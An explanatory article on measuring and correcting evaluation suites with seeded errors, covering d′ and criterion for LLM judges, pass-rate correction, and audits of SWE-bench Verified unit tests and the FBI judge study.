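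The measure d-prime (*d′*) is the distance between the two averages, in standard deviations. The criterion (*c*) is the level at which the judge objects, measured from the midpoint between the averages. With *H* for the detection rate and *F* for the false alarm rate, *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) gives the standard formulas:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ (z(H) + z(F))

Here *z* converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve. For the judge in the example, z(0.65) is 0.39 and z(0.15) is −1.04, so *d′* is about 1.4 and *c* is about 0.33. The positive *c* means this judge leans towards accepting.

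| Judge | Detection rate | False alarm rate | Difference | *d′* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example | 65% | 15% | 50 points | 1.4 | 0.33 |
| Stricter | 85% | 35% | 50 points | 1.4 | −0.33 |
| More lenient | 41% | 5% | 36 points | 1.4 | 0.94 |
| Random | 50% | 50% | 0 points | 0 | 0 |

The top three judges are equally good at telling errors from harmless edits and differ only in strictness. If the lenient judge gives scores, the team may catch more errors by raising the pass mark. If *d′* is low, the team needs a better judge, a better checklist or more information for the judge to read. When Chen, Zheng and colleagues added the long accounts, pooled accuracy fell from 80% to 70%. The judges had become more suspicious, with *c* falling from −0.94 to −1.59, but their ability to discriminate, measured by *d′*, barely changed.

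*d′* is hard to interpret when a rate is 0% or 100%, because *z* is then infinite. The usual correction adds half a detection to the count and one item to the total. With this correction, *z* is 2.64 for 120 detections out of 120 but 1.98 for 20 out of 20, so part of the difference in *d′* between two near-perfect judges may come from the size of the audits. In such cases it is clearer to report the two rates on their own.

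### Correcting a pass rate

The same two rates can correct the suite's ordinary results. If the judge in the example passes 60% of a model's outputs, some of those passes are errors it missed, and some of its fails are false alarms. A true pass rate of 50% would explain the result:

| | Out of 100 | Judge passes |
|---|---|---|
| Good outputs | 50 | 85%, or 42.5 |
| Faulty outputs | 50 | 35%, or 17.5 |
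| Total | 100 | 60 |

In general, if *p* is the observed pass rate,

true pass rate = (p − (1 − H)) ÷ (H − F) = (0.60 − 0.35) ÷ (0.65 − 0.15) = 0.50

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 to estimate disease prevalence from an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to LLM judges and shows that the uncorrected rate can be wrong in either direction. With this judge, the two kinds of mistake cancel out when 70% of outputs are actually good. The uncorrected rate is too high when fewer outputs are good and too low when more are.

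The corrected figure is much less certain than the raw one. If *θ* is the corrected pass rate, *n* the number of ordinary outputs, *m₁* the number of seeded errors and *m₂* the number of harmless edits, its variance is approximately

[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² H(1 − H)/m₁ + θ² F(1 − F)/m₂] ÷ (H − F)²

With 500 outputs, the raw pass rate has an interval of 56% to 64%. For the corrected rate, Lee and colleagues recommend an interval with small-sample adjustments, which runs from 35% to 66%. Grading more outputs would not narrow it much. Even an unlimited number would leave a margin of about 13 points either way, because the two error rates are estimated from only 180 items.

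#### What the correction assumes

Lee and colleagues measure the judge's error rates on real outputs that people have labelled. Using rates from a seeded audit instead assumes that the judge catches real faulty outputs as often as it catches seeded errors, and rejects real good outputs as often as it penalises harmless edits. The estimated pass rate is sensitive to this assumption. If the judge catches 80% of the model's faulty outputs, because they are more obvious than the seeded ones, the true pass rate is 62%, compared with 29% if it catches only 50%.

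The rates may also differ between models. Suppose two models are both right half the time, but the second makes subtler mistakes and the judge catches only 45% of them. The second model's observed pass rate is 70%, compared with 60% for the first. Correcting both with the first model's rates gives 70% for the second and 50% for the first, so the correction widens the gap from 10 percentage points to 20 even though the models are equally accurate.

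Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found this problem in real data. Mistral Large judged biology answers by two models, with a Youden's J of 0.09 for Gemma 3 and 0.38 for Qwen 2.5. Using the same error rates for both models in this data could produce a confident estimate that favoured the weaker model. Fiedler advises checking J for each model and being more cautious when it is lower, because the correction divides by J, which magnifies errors in the other numbers.

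Human labels on a random sample of the model's own outputs avoid the assumption about seeded errors. The simplest form of prediction-powered inference measures the gap between the judge's pass rate and the human pass rate on that sample, then subtracts it from the judge's overall pass rate. If a judge passes 60% of 1,000 outputs, and on a random 100 of them the judge passes 62 and people pass 51, the corrected rate is 60 − 11 = 49%. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, provides software for this and warns that high agreement between a judge and human raters does not make it safe to run statistical tests on the judge's raw scores. Human labels are better for getting an accurate pass rate, while seeded errors are more useful for learning which mistakes go undetected.

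### Results by error class

The 65% in the example could hide very different results for different errors. Here is one way the 78 detections might divide among the six classes of near-miss error:

| Class | Detected | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong value | 20 of 20 | 100% | 84% to 100% |
| Swapped entity | 17 of 20 | 85% | 64% to 95% |
| Invalid step with right answer | 15 of 20 | 75% | 53% to 89% |
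| Overstated certainty | 12 of 20 | 60% | 39% to 78% |
| Dropped condition | 8 of 20 | 40% | 22% to 61% |
| Omitted warning | 6 of 20 | 30% | 15% to 52% |

The judge clearly misses omitted warnings more often than wrong values. We can't tell from these data whether it also misses them more often than dropped conditions, because the intervals for those two error types overlap almost completely.

The six classes are equally common in this audit. If the model's real errors are instead 40% omitted warnings, 30% dropped conditions and 30% wrong values, the same judge's expected detection rate is 0.4 × 30% + 0.3 × 40% + 0.3 × 100% = 54%.

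A perfect score in a small class is weak evidence that the judge rarely misses errors. A judge that missed 14% of all wrong values would still catch 20 in a row about 5% of the time (0.86²⁰ ≈ 0.05), so a score of 20 out of 20 is compatible with a miss rate near 14%. Ruling out a miss rate of 5% with 95% confidence takes 59 detections in a row, and ruling out 1% takes 299. For an important class, such as missing safety warnings, 20 examples are not enough to declare the suite safe. Arawjo's software reports no statistics on fewer than 15 items.

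Averages are most misleading when a judge misses a whole class of errors. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a judge that monitored customer transactions and caught about a fifth of the known error patterns. The paper concludes that a reported error rate near zero gives no information about the true rate. This is right if the judge catches a few patterns and always misses the rest, because the missed errors could be common without producing any flags. It would be too pessimistic if the judge caught a random fifth of all errors, since thousands of conversations without a flag would then suggest that errors are rare.

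### Several errors from one output

The interval of 56% to 73% assumes that the 120 errors are independent. They probably are not if they come from 30 originals, with four errors seeded across the copies of each. A judge that checks one long contract summary superficially may miss all four of its seeded errors.

The usual adjustment divides the number of errors by 1 + (k − 1)ρ, where *k* is the number of errors per original and *ρ* is how strongly results from the same original correlate:

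| Correlation | Equivalent number of independent errors | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 120 | 56% to 73% |
| 0.3 | 63 | 53% to 76% |
| 1 | 30 | 47% to 79% |

The last row counts each original as a single observation, as *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) explains for exam questions that share a reading passage. That paper recommends clustered standard errors, which estimate the correlation from the data. Another option is to resample whole originals many times and see how much the detection rate varies. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) does this with 82 scientific papers. It also draws new values for the judge's error rates each time, so the interval for its corrected figure includes uncertainty from both the sample of papers and the judge's error rates.

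*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) notes that both methods tend to understate the uncertainty when there are only a few originals, so it is better to seed two errors into each of 60 outputs than 12 into each of 10. Grading the same altered output five times does not increase the number of errors tested. Chen, Zheng and colleagues collected 4,551 verdicts but treated the 19 underlying tasks as the unit of analysis.

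### Redundant mutants

Errors can also overlap in what they test. One mutant makes another redundant, or "subsumes" it, if every test that detects the first also detects the second. The two need not be identical. Parsai and Demeyer (2017), in *Dynamic Mutant Subsumption Analysis using LittleDarwin*, use a function that multiplies *a* by *b* by adding *a* to a total *b* times. If *b* is negative, the function first reverses the sign of both numbers. They make eight mutants, two of which are equivalent to the original. Here are the other six, with the result of a single test that checks 2 × 3 = 6:

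| Mutants | Inputs that reveal them | Result for 2 × 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Two that fail to reverse a sign | *a* is not zero and *b* is negative | both survive |
| Three that subtract, reverse signs at the wrong time or count the wrong way | neither number is zero | all detected |
| One that breaks the loop's stopping rule | *a* is not zero | detected |

The test detects four of the six mutants, or 67%. But any test that catches either of the first two also catches the other five, so Parsai and Demeyer would keep only one of those two. The test misses that mutant, so its score drops to zero. The lower score directly reflects the gap in the test, which never uses a negative number.

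Seeded errors in prose can also be redundant. A judge that catches a notice period changed from 30 days to 90 will almost certainly catch a change to 9,000, so adding the second error mostly adds an easy detection. With several judges, or several versions of a checklist, the auditor can identify redundant errors by looking for those that every grader catches whenever it catches some harder one. With only two or three graders, many errors will seem redundant by chance.

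Removing every redundant error leaves only the hardest ones, so the detection rate on this reduced set is a poor guide to how often a suite catches typical mistakes. The reduced set is still better for comparing suites or finding gaps. The full set, with repeats of the same error removed, gives a better estimate of how often a suite catches the kinds of error in that set.

### Estimating how many errors remain

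In 1972 Harlan Mills of IBM used error seeding to estimate how many bugs a program still contained. The method works like estimating the fish in a lake by releasing marked ones and seeing how many turn up in the next catch. If testers find 60 of 100 seeded bugs, they are finding 60% of what is there. If they also find 30 native bugs, meaning ones that were in the program already, those should be 60% of the native total:

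native errors = 30 ÷ (60 ÷ 100) = 50

About 20 native bugs would then remain. An auditor could apply this to a batch of model outputs by mixing in altered ones and having someone check which of the errors the suite flags in the unaltered outputs are real. Because of chance, the interval for 60 out of 100 is 50% to 69%, which puts the native total anywhere from 43 to 60. That range doesn't account for chance in how many native errors the suite finds.

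A larger problem is that the method works only if native errors are exactly as easy to find as seeded ones, and there is evidence that seeded and real errors differ. If the seeded errors are easier and the suite finds only 30% of the native ones, there are 100 native errors and 70 remain undetected. If the seeded errors are harder and the suite finds 90% of the native ones, there are about 33 and only 3 remain undetected. Both cases produce the same counts of 60 and 30 as the case where the two kinds are equally easy to find, so the audit can't show which is true.

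Estimating each class separately helps when some classes are harder to detect than others. Suppose the suite found 45 of the 50 wrong values and 15 of the 50 omissions among the 100 seeded errors. If it also found 18 native wrong values and 12 native omissions, the estimated totals are 18 ÷ 0.9 = 20 and 12 ÷ 0.3 = 40. That makes 60 native errors, instead of the 50 estimated from both classes combined, and 28 of the 30 that remain are omissions. The estimate still leaves out any class of error that nobody seeded and the suite cannot detect.

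## Auditing the unit tests of coding benchmarks

Error seeding is most developed for unit tests, because an auditor can run a faulty program and see what it does. Two teams have used it to audit a whole benchmark, in both cases SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks that was long a standard measure of models' coding ability.

### How SWE-bench Verified grades a patch

Each task comes from the history of one of 12 open-source Python projects. A user reported a problem (the issue), and a developer fixed it by changing the code (the patch) and adding tests. The model gets the issue and the code as it was before the fix, and has to write its own patch. It sees neither the tests nor the developer's fix, which is called the reference patch. The benchmark then runs two sets of tests on the model's patch:

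- tests that fail on the old code and pass with the reference patch, which check that the problem is gone
- tests that pass both before and after the fix, which check that nothing else broke

If every test passes, the task counts as solved. Nobody reads the patch.

The developers wrote these tests to confirm their own fix, so they had little reason to guard against mistakes someone else might make. When OpenAI selected the 500 tasks in 2024, three software engineers reviewed each candidate and rejected those with unfair tests or vague issues. But it is easier for a reviewer to spot an overly strict test than to notice that a test is missing.

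OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified in February 2026. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) gives two reasons. One is that models have seen some of the tasks in training, since every frontier model OpenAI checked could reproduce the reference patch or exact details of the issue for some tasks. The other is that the tests reject correct patches. OpenAI audited 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them (about 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark). Most of the flawed tasks had tests that required details the issue doesn't mention, such as a function name, or that checked features it doesn't describe.

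OpenAI's audit started from tasks that a model kept failing, so it was well suited to finding tests that are too strict but not ones that are too lenient. Seeding errors can find the lenient ones. The methods work on any benchmark that comes with reference solutions and tests, although the agents in the two audits are now old and the benchmark is in decline.

### Adding tests without seeding errors

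EvalPlus (2023) strengthened HumanEval and MBPP, the two sets of short Python problems that Kiele and colleagues later used. It makes new test inputs by altering existing ones, for example by removing or repeating an item in a list. This differs from mutation testing, which alters the program. The enlarged suites had about 80 times as many tests, and models' pass rates fell by 15% to 20%.

Adding a test to a SWE-bench task takes more than a new input, because the test has to go into the right file of a large project and import the right parts of it. In *UTBoost*, Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o find the place and write the test. They ran each new test on the reference patch and on agents' patches that had passed the original tests. Two of the researchers then read each agent's patch that behaved differently from the reference patch. The team found 26 tasks in SWE-bench Verified with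 inadequate tests, and 92 of the 584 accepted patches for those tasks were wrong.

One of these tasks concerned Seaborn, a library for drawing charts. The task was to make a curve-fitting function handle missing values in *x* or *y*, but the original test only included data with values missing from both. One agent's patch removed the missing values from *x* and *y* separately and raised an error if the two lists then differed in length. The patch passed the original test but failed whenever only *x* had missing values.

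Yu, Zhu and colleagues also found mistakes in the script that reads the test results. In some logs, a test's name and its result are on different lines, and the script mistook a description of the test for its name. Correcting the script revealed 79 wrong patches, which brought the total to 169 after allowing for overlap. Better tests cannot fix this kind of problem, but an auditor might notice it by running mutants through the benchmark's entire scoring process instead of only the tests.

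UTBoost finds a gap in a task's tests only if some agent has already written a wrong patch that passes them. It therefore could not examine the 18.4% of tasks that no agent had yet solved. Using mutants of the reference patch removes this dependence on agents.

### How one survivor becomes one new test

A task from Django, a web framework, asks for a change in how Django gives a database password to the command-line program for PostgreSQL. The password has to go into an environment variable called PGPASSWORD. Environment variables must be strings, so the reference patch converts the password to one. Leaving out the conversion is a near-miss error:

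```
# Reference patch
if passwd: env['PGPASSWORD'] = str(passwd)

# Seeded error
if passwd: env['PGPASSWORD'] = passwd
```

The original test, slightly simplified, uses a password that is already a string. Both versions pass it, so the seeded error survives. A new test with a number as the password tells them apart:

```
# Original test
args, pgpassword = run({'password': 'secret'})
assert pgpassword == 'secret'

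# New test
args, pgpassword = run({'password': 123456})
assert pgpassword == '123456'
```

Agents do make this mistake. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) added a test with a non-string password, and this test rejected 25 agents' patches that had passed the original test.

It is debatable whether all 25 deserved to fail. The issue, as Yu, Cao and colleagues summarise it, doesn't mention numeric passwords, and a maintainer could reasonably say that passwords are always strings. The new test checks for the reference patch's behaviour, which may go beyond what the issue asked for. Both audits run this risk because they derive their new tests from reference patches.

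The same original test has other gaps because it simulates only an environment in which PGPASSWORD is not yet set and the PostgreSQL program always succeeds. Li and colleagues found a survivor that skips the check for errors and also goes wrong if PGPASSWORD already has a value.

### PROBE

That survivor came from PROBE, the method that Li and colleagues describe in *Probe to Generate*. PROBE makes its mutants in the functions that the reference patch changed, using two sources:

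- 32 operators taken from existing Python tools, such as replacing a condition with `False`, swapping `and` with `or`, or skipping a loop. Each operator gets ten attempts per patch, and each attempt changes one randomly chosen place.
- GPT-5-mini, which writes ten variants per task. The prompt contains the issue, the reference patch and the existing tests, and asks for a plausible, slightly wrong version that is likely to pass those tests.

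PROBE filters out duplicates, likely equivalent mutants and any variant that changes files that the reference patch doesn't, then runs the benchmark's tests on the rest.

At least one mutant survived in 385 of the 500 tasks (77%). Mutants from the operators survived in 50 tasks and mutants from the LLM in 380, with 45 tasks in both groups. This difference is weak evidence that LLMs imitate mistakes better than rules do, because only the LLM had seen the tests, an advantage that Kiele and colleagues found to be very large. For the same reason, the 77% is not an estimate of how often the tests would miss an ordinary mistake.

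About half the survivors from each source changed a condition. In 55 of the 209 operator-made survivors, the operator had replaced a condition with `False`, so the code that depended on it could never run, yet every test still passed.

Li and colleagues examined 77 of the affected tasks by hand and sorted the weaknesses in their tests into four patterns:

| Weakness | Tasks | Example from Django |
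|---|---|---|
| Too few inputs | 43 | The fix passes on several security settings, but the test tries only one |
| Part of the patch never runs | 15 | The fix changes both default and customised behaviour, but the test covers only the customised kind |
| Weak checks | 13 | The function should return `Page` objects, but the test turns them into lists and compares only the contents |
| Missing context | 6 | The test never runs with PGPASSWORD already set |

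Only the second pattern is sure to show up in a coverage report, because the others can occur in code that the tests run in full.

#### From survivors to new tests

For each survivor, GPT-5-mini compares the mutant with the reference patch and decides whether the mutant breaks the issue's requirements or is another valid solution. If it breaks them, the model writes tests that use only the project's public functions. PROBE keeps a test if the reference patch passes it and at least one survivor fails it.

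PROBE next rewrites the reference patch in ways that preserve its behaviour, such as renaming variables, turning a `for` loop into a `while` loop, or writing *b* > *a* for *a* < *b*. A test that fails on a rewritten version must depend on how the code is written, so PROBE discards it. An LLM also looks for tests tied to details of the reference patch. Together these checks reduce the candidate tests from 1,316 to 1,014.

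The rewrites catch only one kind of unfair test. Because they preserve everything the reference patch does, they cannot expose a test that requires behaviour the issue left open, such as the exact wording of an error message. Only the LLM's screening can catch those tests.

Li and colleagues then reran the patches of ten leading agents. Scores fell by 4.2 to 9.0 percentage points, with an average of 6.6. The new tests rejected 329 (8.5%) of the 3,851 patches that the original tests had accepted. Two researchers read 66 of the rejected patches and found only one whose rejection was debatable, so it is unlikely that more than about 8% of all the rejections were debatable. Repeating the whole process twice gave average falls of 7.1 and 6.2 points, so the result doesn't depend on a single run of the LLM.

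They also ran UTBoost on the same agents with the same model. It rejected 129 patches, only 14 of which were among PROBE's 329. If most patches in each set really are wrong, each method misses most of what the other finds, so a suite strengthened by either one alone still has many gaps.

### The gap between 385 and 211

PROBE's 1,014 tests cover 211 tasks, far fewer than the 385 with survivors:

| Stage | Tasks | Share of benchmark |
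|---|---|---|
| At least one mutant survives | 385 | 77% |
| PROBE produces a candidate test | 236 | 47% |
| At least one test passes every check | 211 | 42% |

Li and colleagues do not explain why 149 tasks had survivors but no candidate test, but there are at least three possible reasons. Some survivors may be equivalent mutants that the filters missed. Others may behave differently in a way the issue allows, and the prompt tells the model not to treat such differences as errors. In both cases, the original tests correctly accepted the survivor. But GPT-5-mini may also have failed to write a working test for a real error, which would leave a gap in the original suite.

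In another 25 tasks, PROBE discarded every candidate test because it depended on details of the reference patch. The survivors in these tasks might be real errors that a better-written test would catch, or they might differ from the reference patch only in details that don't matter.

The 42% is the better-supported figure for how much of the benchmark has weak tests. Each of those 211 tasks has a test that the reference patch passes and a survivor fails, which proves that the two behave differently. It does not prove that the issue rules out the survivor's behaviour. The evidence for that is the LLM's judgement and the researchers' reading of rejected patches. The 77% counts every survivor as an error, so leftover equivalent mutants would inflate it, as Li and colleagues acknowledge. If someone read 50 survivors from the 174 tasks without a final test, the range would narrow considerably.

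Both true figures could be higher, because PROBE tried a limited number of mutants per task. A task with no surviving mutants may still have weak tests.

### SWE-ABS

Yu, Cao and colleagues add tests before introducing mutants. GPT-5 first reads the issue, the reference patch and the original tests, then writes new tests for unusual cases. They then prompt it to find and loosen tests that merely copy the reference patch, for instance by requiring its exact error message. Next, a program analysis identifies the lines in the same function or class that affect the patch or depend on it. If the tests don't execute all of these lines, GPT-5 writes more tests to cover the missing ones.

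In the second stage, GPT-5 writes up to two mutants per task, each meant to be wrong but pass the original tests. One task is to make Astropy, an astronomy library, read a file format in which commands and the missing-value marker `NO` can be in any mix of upper and lower case. The mutant accepts `NO` and `no` but not `No`. The original tests use only the first two spellings.

A majority vote of three LLM verdicts decides whether each mutant concerns the issue and whether it is equivalent to the reference patch. These decisions matched a human's on 98 of 100 mutants. If a wrong mutant passes the first stage's tests, GPT-5 writes a test that rejects it. If an equivalent mutant fails them, GPT-5 loosens the test it failed, so equivalent mutants are useful here as harmless edits that reveal overly strict tests.

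The strengthened tests rejected 2,184 (20%) of the 11,041 previously accepted patches from the 30 leading agents at the end of 2025. The top agent, TRAE with the Doubao-Seed-Code model, fell from 78.80% to 62.20% and from first place to fifth. The process cost about $1,250 for the whole benchmark. Yu, Cao and colleagues analysed 100 of the rejected patches and attributed 47 of the rejections to faulty logic and 35 to incomplete fixes.

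They also measured how much each step contributed:

| Tests added | Tasks in which an accepted patch now fails | Average fall in score |
|---|---|---|
| Initial tests | 190 | 10.3 points |
| Initial tests and coverage | 198 | 11.3 points |
| Initial tests, coverage and mutants | 251 | 14.6 points |

Most of the effect came from asking a capable model for more tests. Looking for unexecuted lines added only eight tasks, which fits the earlier evidence that tests can run code without checking it. The mutants added 53 tasks and account for about a fifth of the fall in scores. This may understate their value, because they were added after the other tests had closed the easier gaps. No run used mutants alone.

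### New tests that reject correct patches

Making a suite stricter can also make it worse, because the added tests could reject correct solutions. Yu, Cao and colleagues read the new tests for all 500 tasks and found that 53 tasks had a test that required details specific to the reference patch.

In one of these, pytest, a testing tool, crashed when it tried to display certain binary values. The reference patch displays them safely and also happens to cut the text to 42 characters. One new test failed any patch that displayed more than 42 characters, although the issue asked only for the crash to stop. Yu, Cao and colleagues corrected such tests by rewriting or removing the offending checks, and the results above come from the corrected suite. They also calculated the results without the 53 tasks:

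| | Tasks in which an accepted patch now fails | Patches rejected | Average fall in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the 53 tasks, corrected | 251 | 2,184 | 14.6 points |
| Without them | 206 | 1,683 | 11.2 points |

The difference is larger than the number of tasks would suggest. Even after correction, the 53 tasks produced 501 rejections, more than nine per task, compared with fewer than four per task in the rest of the benchmark. Some of the corrected tests may still be too strict, or agents may make more real mistakes on these tasks, perhaps because the issues omit more details. Reading a sample of the 501 rejected patches could show why the rate is higher. Until then, 11.2 points is the more cautious figure.

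Yu, Cao and colleagues describe the 53 tasks as a false-negative rate of 10.6%. This figure is the share of tasks with at least one unfair test. It differs from a false alarm rate, which is the share of correct patches that the tests reject, because an unfair test might reject nearly every correct patch for its task or almost none.

They applied the same method to 150 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark, and found that 97 of them had at least one accepted patch that failed. The best agent at the time solved only 46% of SWE-bench Pro, so a benchmark can be hard for models and still have weak tests. However, they report checking by hand for over-strict tests only on SWE-bench Verified, so some of the 97 may be false alarms.

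OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as the replacement for SWE-bench Verified, then withdrew the recommendation after an audit. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken, some because their tests are too strict and others because their tests let incomplete fixes pass. Human reviewers chose weak tests as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks in the benchmark. That is far below 97 out of 150, but the reviewers read only the tasks that an automatic filter had flagged. A task can also have a gap in its tests without a reviewer calling it broken.

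### Why the two audits disagree about scores

SWE-ABS lowered scores about twice as much as PROBE. The choice of agents is not the reason, because seven agents appear in both studies with the same original score:

| Agent | Original score | Fall with PROBE | Fall with SWE-ABS |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRAE with Doubao-Seed-Code | 78.8% | 6.4 | 16.6 |
| live-SWE-agent with Gemini 3 Pro | 77.4% | 6.0 | 12.0 |
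| Atlassian Rovo Dev | 76.8% | 8.0 | 15.6 |
| EPAM AI | 76.8% | 7.4 | 13.0 |
| ACoder | 76.4% | 7.4 | 14.6 |
| TRAE (earlier version) | 75.2% | 9.0 | 17.2 |
| Harness AI | 74.8% | 7.0 | 14.4 |
| Average | 76.6% | 7.3 | 14.8 |

The most likely reason SWE-ABS lowered scores more than PROBE is the rule for keeping a test. PROBE keeps a test only if it detects a surviving mutant, so its new tests are limited to the errors that its mutants happened to contain. SWE-ABS has no such rule in its first stage, and the tests from that stage alone lowered scores by 10.3 points, more than all of PROBE's tests together. The number of mutants can't explain the difference, since SWE-ABS used no more than two per task.

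Tests that were not written in response to a surviving seeded error can catch errors nobody thought to seed, but they can also be unfair without anyone noticing. PROBE discarded suspect tests automatically, while Yu, Cao and colleagues repaired theirs and kept the tasks. Excluding the 53 repaired tasks narrows the gap between the two studies by more than three points.

The model that writes the tests also affects how far scores fall. PROBE used GPT-5-mini, and SWE-ABS used the larger GPT-5. On a sample of 50 tasks, replacing GPT-5 with GLM-4.7 reduced the average fall in scores under SWE-ABS from 19.4 points to 15.9. UTBoost's results also vary between the two studies. It lowered scores by an average of 2.4 points when Li and colleagues ran it with GPT-5-mini, but by only 0.7 points in the comparison by Yu, Cao and colleagues.

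The audits agree better on which agents lose most. In both, the earlier version of TRAE fell the most of the seven agents and live-SWE-agent the least, though their results differ for TRAE with Doubao-Seed-Code. Nobody has run both sets of tests on the same patches and had people judge the disagreements. For now, between 8.5% and 20% of the accepted patches look wrong, depending on which tests one trusts, and the true share could be higher because both suites still have gaps.

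Benchmark makers can also seed errors while they are building the tasks. *LoLBench* (2026), a benchmark of long programming projects in large systems, uses LLMs to alter one section of the written proposal that describes the work and then change the reference solution to match. The result is a complete program built on a misreading of one requirement, which is closer to a conceptual mistake than a swapped operator is. Each mutant must come with the requirement it violates and a situation in which it behaves differently from the reference. The benchmark gained 622 tests that detect such mutants.

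### Using mutants to grade tests that models write

If models are to write the missing tests, it matters how well they write them. *SWE-Mutation* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) measured this by running model-written test suites on mutants. The benchmark has 2,636 mutants from 800 tasks, including 1,664 from the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified.

An agent based on Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the mutants, using five kinds of error that models often make in such tasks. Every mutant had to fail at least one of the benchmark's own tests, which confirms that it is wrong. PROBE does the reverse and looks for mutants that pass those tests. Sun and colleagues then had a model write ten test suites for each task and selected mutants that passed more than three of them.

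The verification rate is the share of tasks for which the model's test suite fails on the original bug and passes on the correct fix. The detection rate is the share of mutants that the suite detects, excluding those that the project's existing tests catch. DeepSeek-V3.1, now an old model, scored 10.20% on verification and 36.15% on detection.

Across the seven models, average detection was 71.04% on conventional mutants and 39.81% on the new ones. Sun and colleagues take the lower figure as a sign that their mutants are more realistic. But they had chosen the mutants for getting past LLM-written tests, so the low detection rate was partly a result of how they selected them. Replacing Claude Sonnet 4 as the mutant writer with either of two other models changed detection rates by less than 1.5 points, so the choice of writer does not explain the result.

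Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SWEPatchTest*, tested newer models and measured both kinds of mistake. Instead of mutants they used patches that coding agents had written for 619 tasks, 27,749 of them correct and 54,830 incorrect according to the official tests. These are results for four of the models:

| Model writing the tests | Incorrect patches rejected | Correct patches accepted | Youden's J | Tasks with every verdict right |
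|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 88.6% | 50.2% | 0.39 | 9.2% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 83.7% | 62.2% | 0.46 | 7.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 85.9% | 66.8% | 0.53 | 7.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 74.1% | 76.5% | 0.51 | 5.5% |

GPT-5.6 Sol's tests rejected the most incorrect patches but accepted only half of the correct ones. An audit that seeded errors but no harmless edits would have ranked it first. It ranks last of the four by Youden's J, which also counts false alarms.

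The figures in the last column are low partly because the standard is strict. A task has about 45 correct and 89 incorrect patches on average, and a single wrong verdict on any of them fails the task. Lu and colleagues also removed tasks that were easy for most models. GPT-5.6 Sol's lead over the two next-best models on this measure is not statistically significant.

Some of the apparent mistakes may not be the models' fault, because the official tests used to label the patches can be wrong. One task concerns Caddy, a web server that failed to start if a setting listed several network addresses. GPT-5.6 Sol's test didn't check the order of the addresses, as the official tests do. It also required an error when the setting was empty, which the official tests don't require. As a result, it accepted a patch labelled incorrect and rejected one labelled correct. The issue mentions neither requirement,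 so it is unclear from the issue alone which tests were right.

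## Auditing LLM judges

Unlike a unit test, which catches only what it was written to check, an LLM judge can flag a wrong date without being told to check dates. It can also miss a wrong date when told to check for one. Seeded errors can show how often each happens, provided the judge has enough information to catch them. Errors missed because the checklist has no item for them are a separate problem.

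### The FBI study

FBI (Doddapaneni et al., 2024) was one of the early large audits of LLM judges. It used 2,400 altered versions of GPT-4-Turbo's answers to 500 prompts. Of these, 1,884 contain an error from one of 22 categories, which cover factual accuracy, reasoning, instruction following and long-form writing. The other 516 are harmless edits, either failed attempts to introduce an error or paraphrases written by Gemini 1.5 Pro. A change counted as an error only if the graduate students who checked it thought it should lower the answer's mark.

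The study tested five LLM judges, all now old, in three formats: scoring one answer, choosing the better of two, and scoring an answer with the original as a reference. GPT-4-Turbo was the best of the five when there was no reference. It missed 54% of the factual errors when asked for a score and an explanation, 73% when also given a grading rubric, and 11% when given the reference answer. Doddapaneni and colleagues concluded that GPT-4-Turbo scored single answers better with simpler instructions.

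Their harmless edits cast doubt on that conclusion. The last column here subtracts the share of harmless edits that changed GPT-4-Turbo's verdict from the share of factual errors it detected:

| What GPT-4-Turbo had to do | Factual errors missed | Harmless edits that left the verdict unchanged | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give a score and an explanation | 54% | 71% | 0.17 |
| The same, with a rubric | 73% | 96% | 0.23 |
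| Choose the better answer, without explaining | 52% | 93% | 0.41 |
| Choose, with detailed rules and a quality to focus on | 42% | 72% | 0.30 |
| Score against the reference answer | 11% | 63% | 0.52 |

With plain scoring, GPT-4-Turbo detected 46% of the factual errors but also changed its score for 29% of the harmless edits. With the rubric, it detected only 27% of the errors but changed its score for just 4% of the harmless edits. Subtracting the second rate from the first gives 0.17 for plain scoring and 0.23 for the rubric, so the rubric is better at separating errors from harmless edits. The gap is wider when measured by *d′* (0.5 against 1.1). Similarly, when the judge compared two answers, it missed fewer errors with detailed rules, but the difference between the two rates was larger when it was asked only to choose.

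This calculation is uncertain. The 0.06 lead could be due to chance, since its 95% interval runs from about −0.01 to 0.14 if the samples are independent. The harmless edits are pooled over all four kinds of task, so the rate for factual answers alone may differ. Some of the scores that changed after harmless edits may also have gone up, which would not be a false alarm. If half of them did, plain scoring would be ahead again, at roughly 0.31 against 0.25. Even then, its lead in detection would shrink from 19 percentage points to about 6, so most of that lead came from changing scores more often, whether or not the answer contained an error.

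The rubric also used a scale of 1 to 3, which leaves little room for a small deduction. Widening the scale to 1 to 5 improved detection slightly.

Giving the judge a reference answer helped most, but this test was unusually favourable to it. The altered answer was made from the reference itself, so any difference stood out, whereas a real output rarely matches a reference word for word. The measure is different too, because an error counted as missed only if the altered answer got a perfect score. A judge can therefore miss few errors simply by rarely giving perfect scores. With a reference, Llama 3 70B missed just 1% of the factual errors, but it gave perfect scores to only 13% of the harmless edits. The gap between those two rates is 12 percentage points, far below GPT-4-Turbo's 52.

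Doddapaneni and colleagues had GPT-3.5-Turbo read the judges' explanations for altered answers that scored the same as their originals, to see how often judges named an error without lowering the score. Counting these errors as detected improved the results only slightly. In most misses, therefore, the judges didn't mention the error at all, and a stricter rule for deducting marks would not have caught it.

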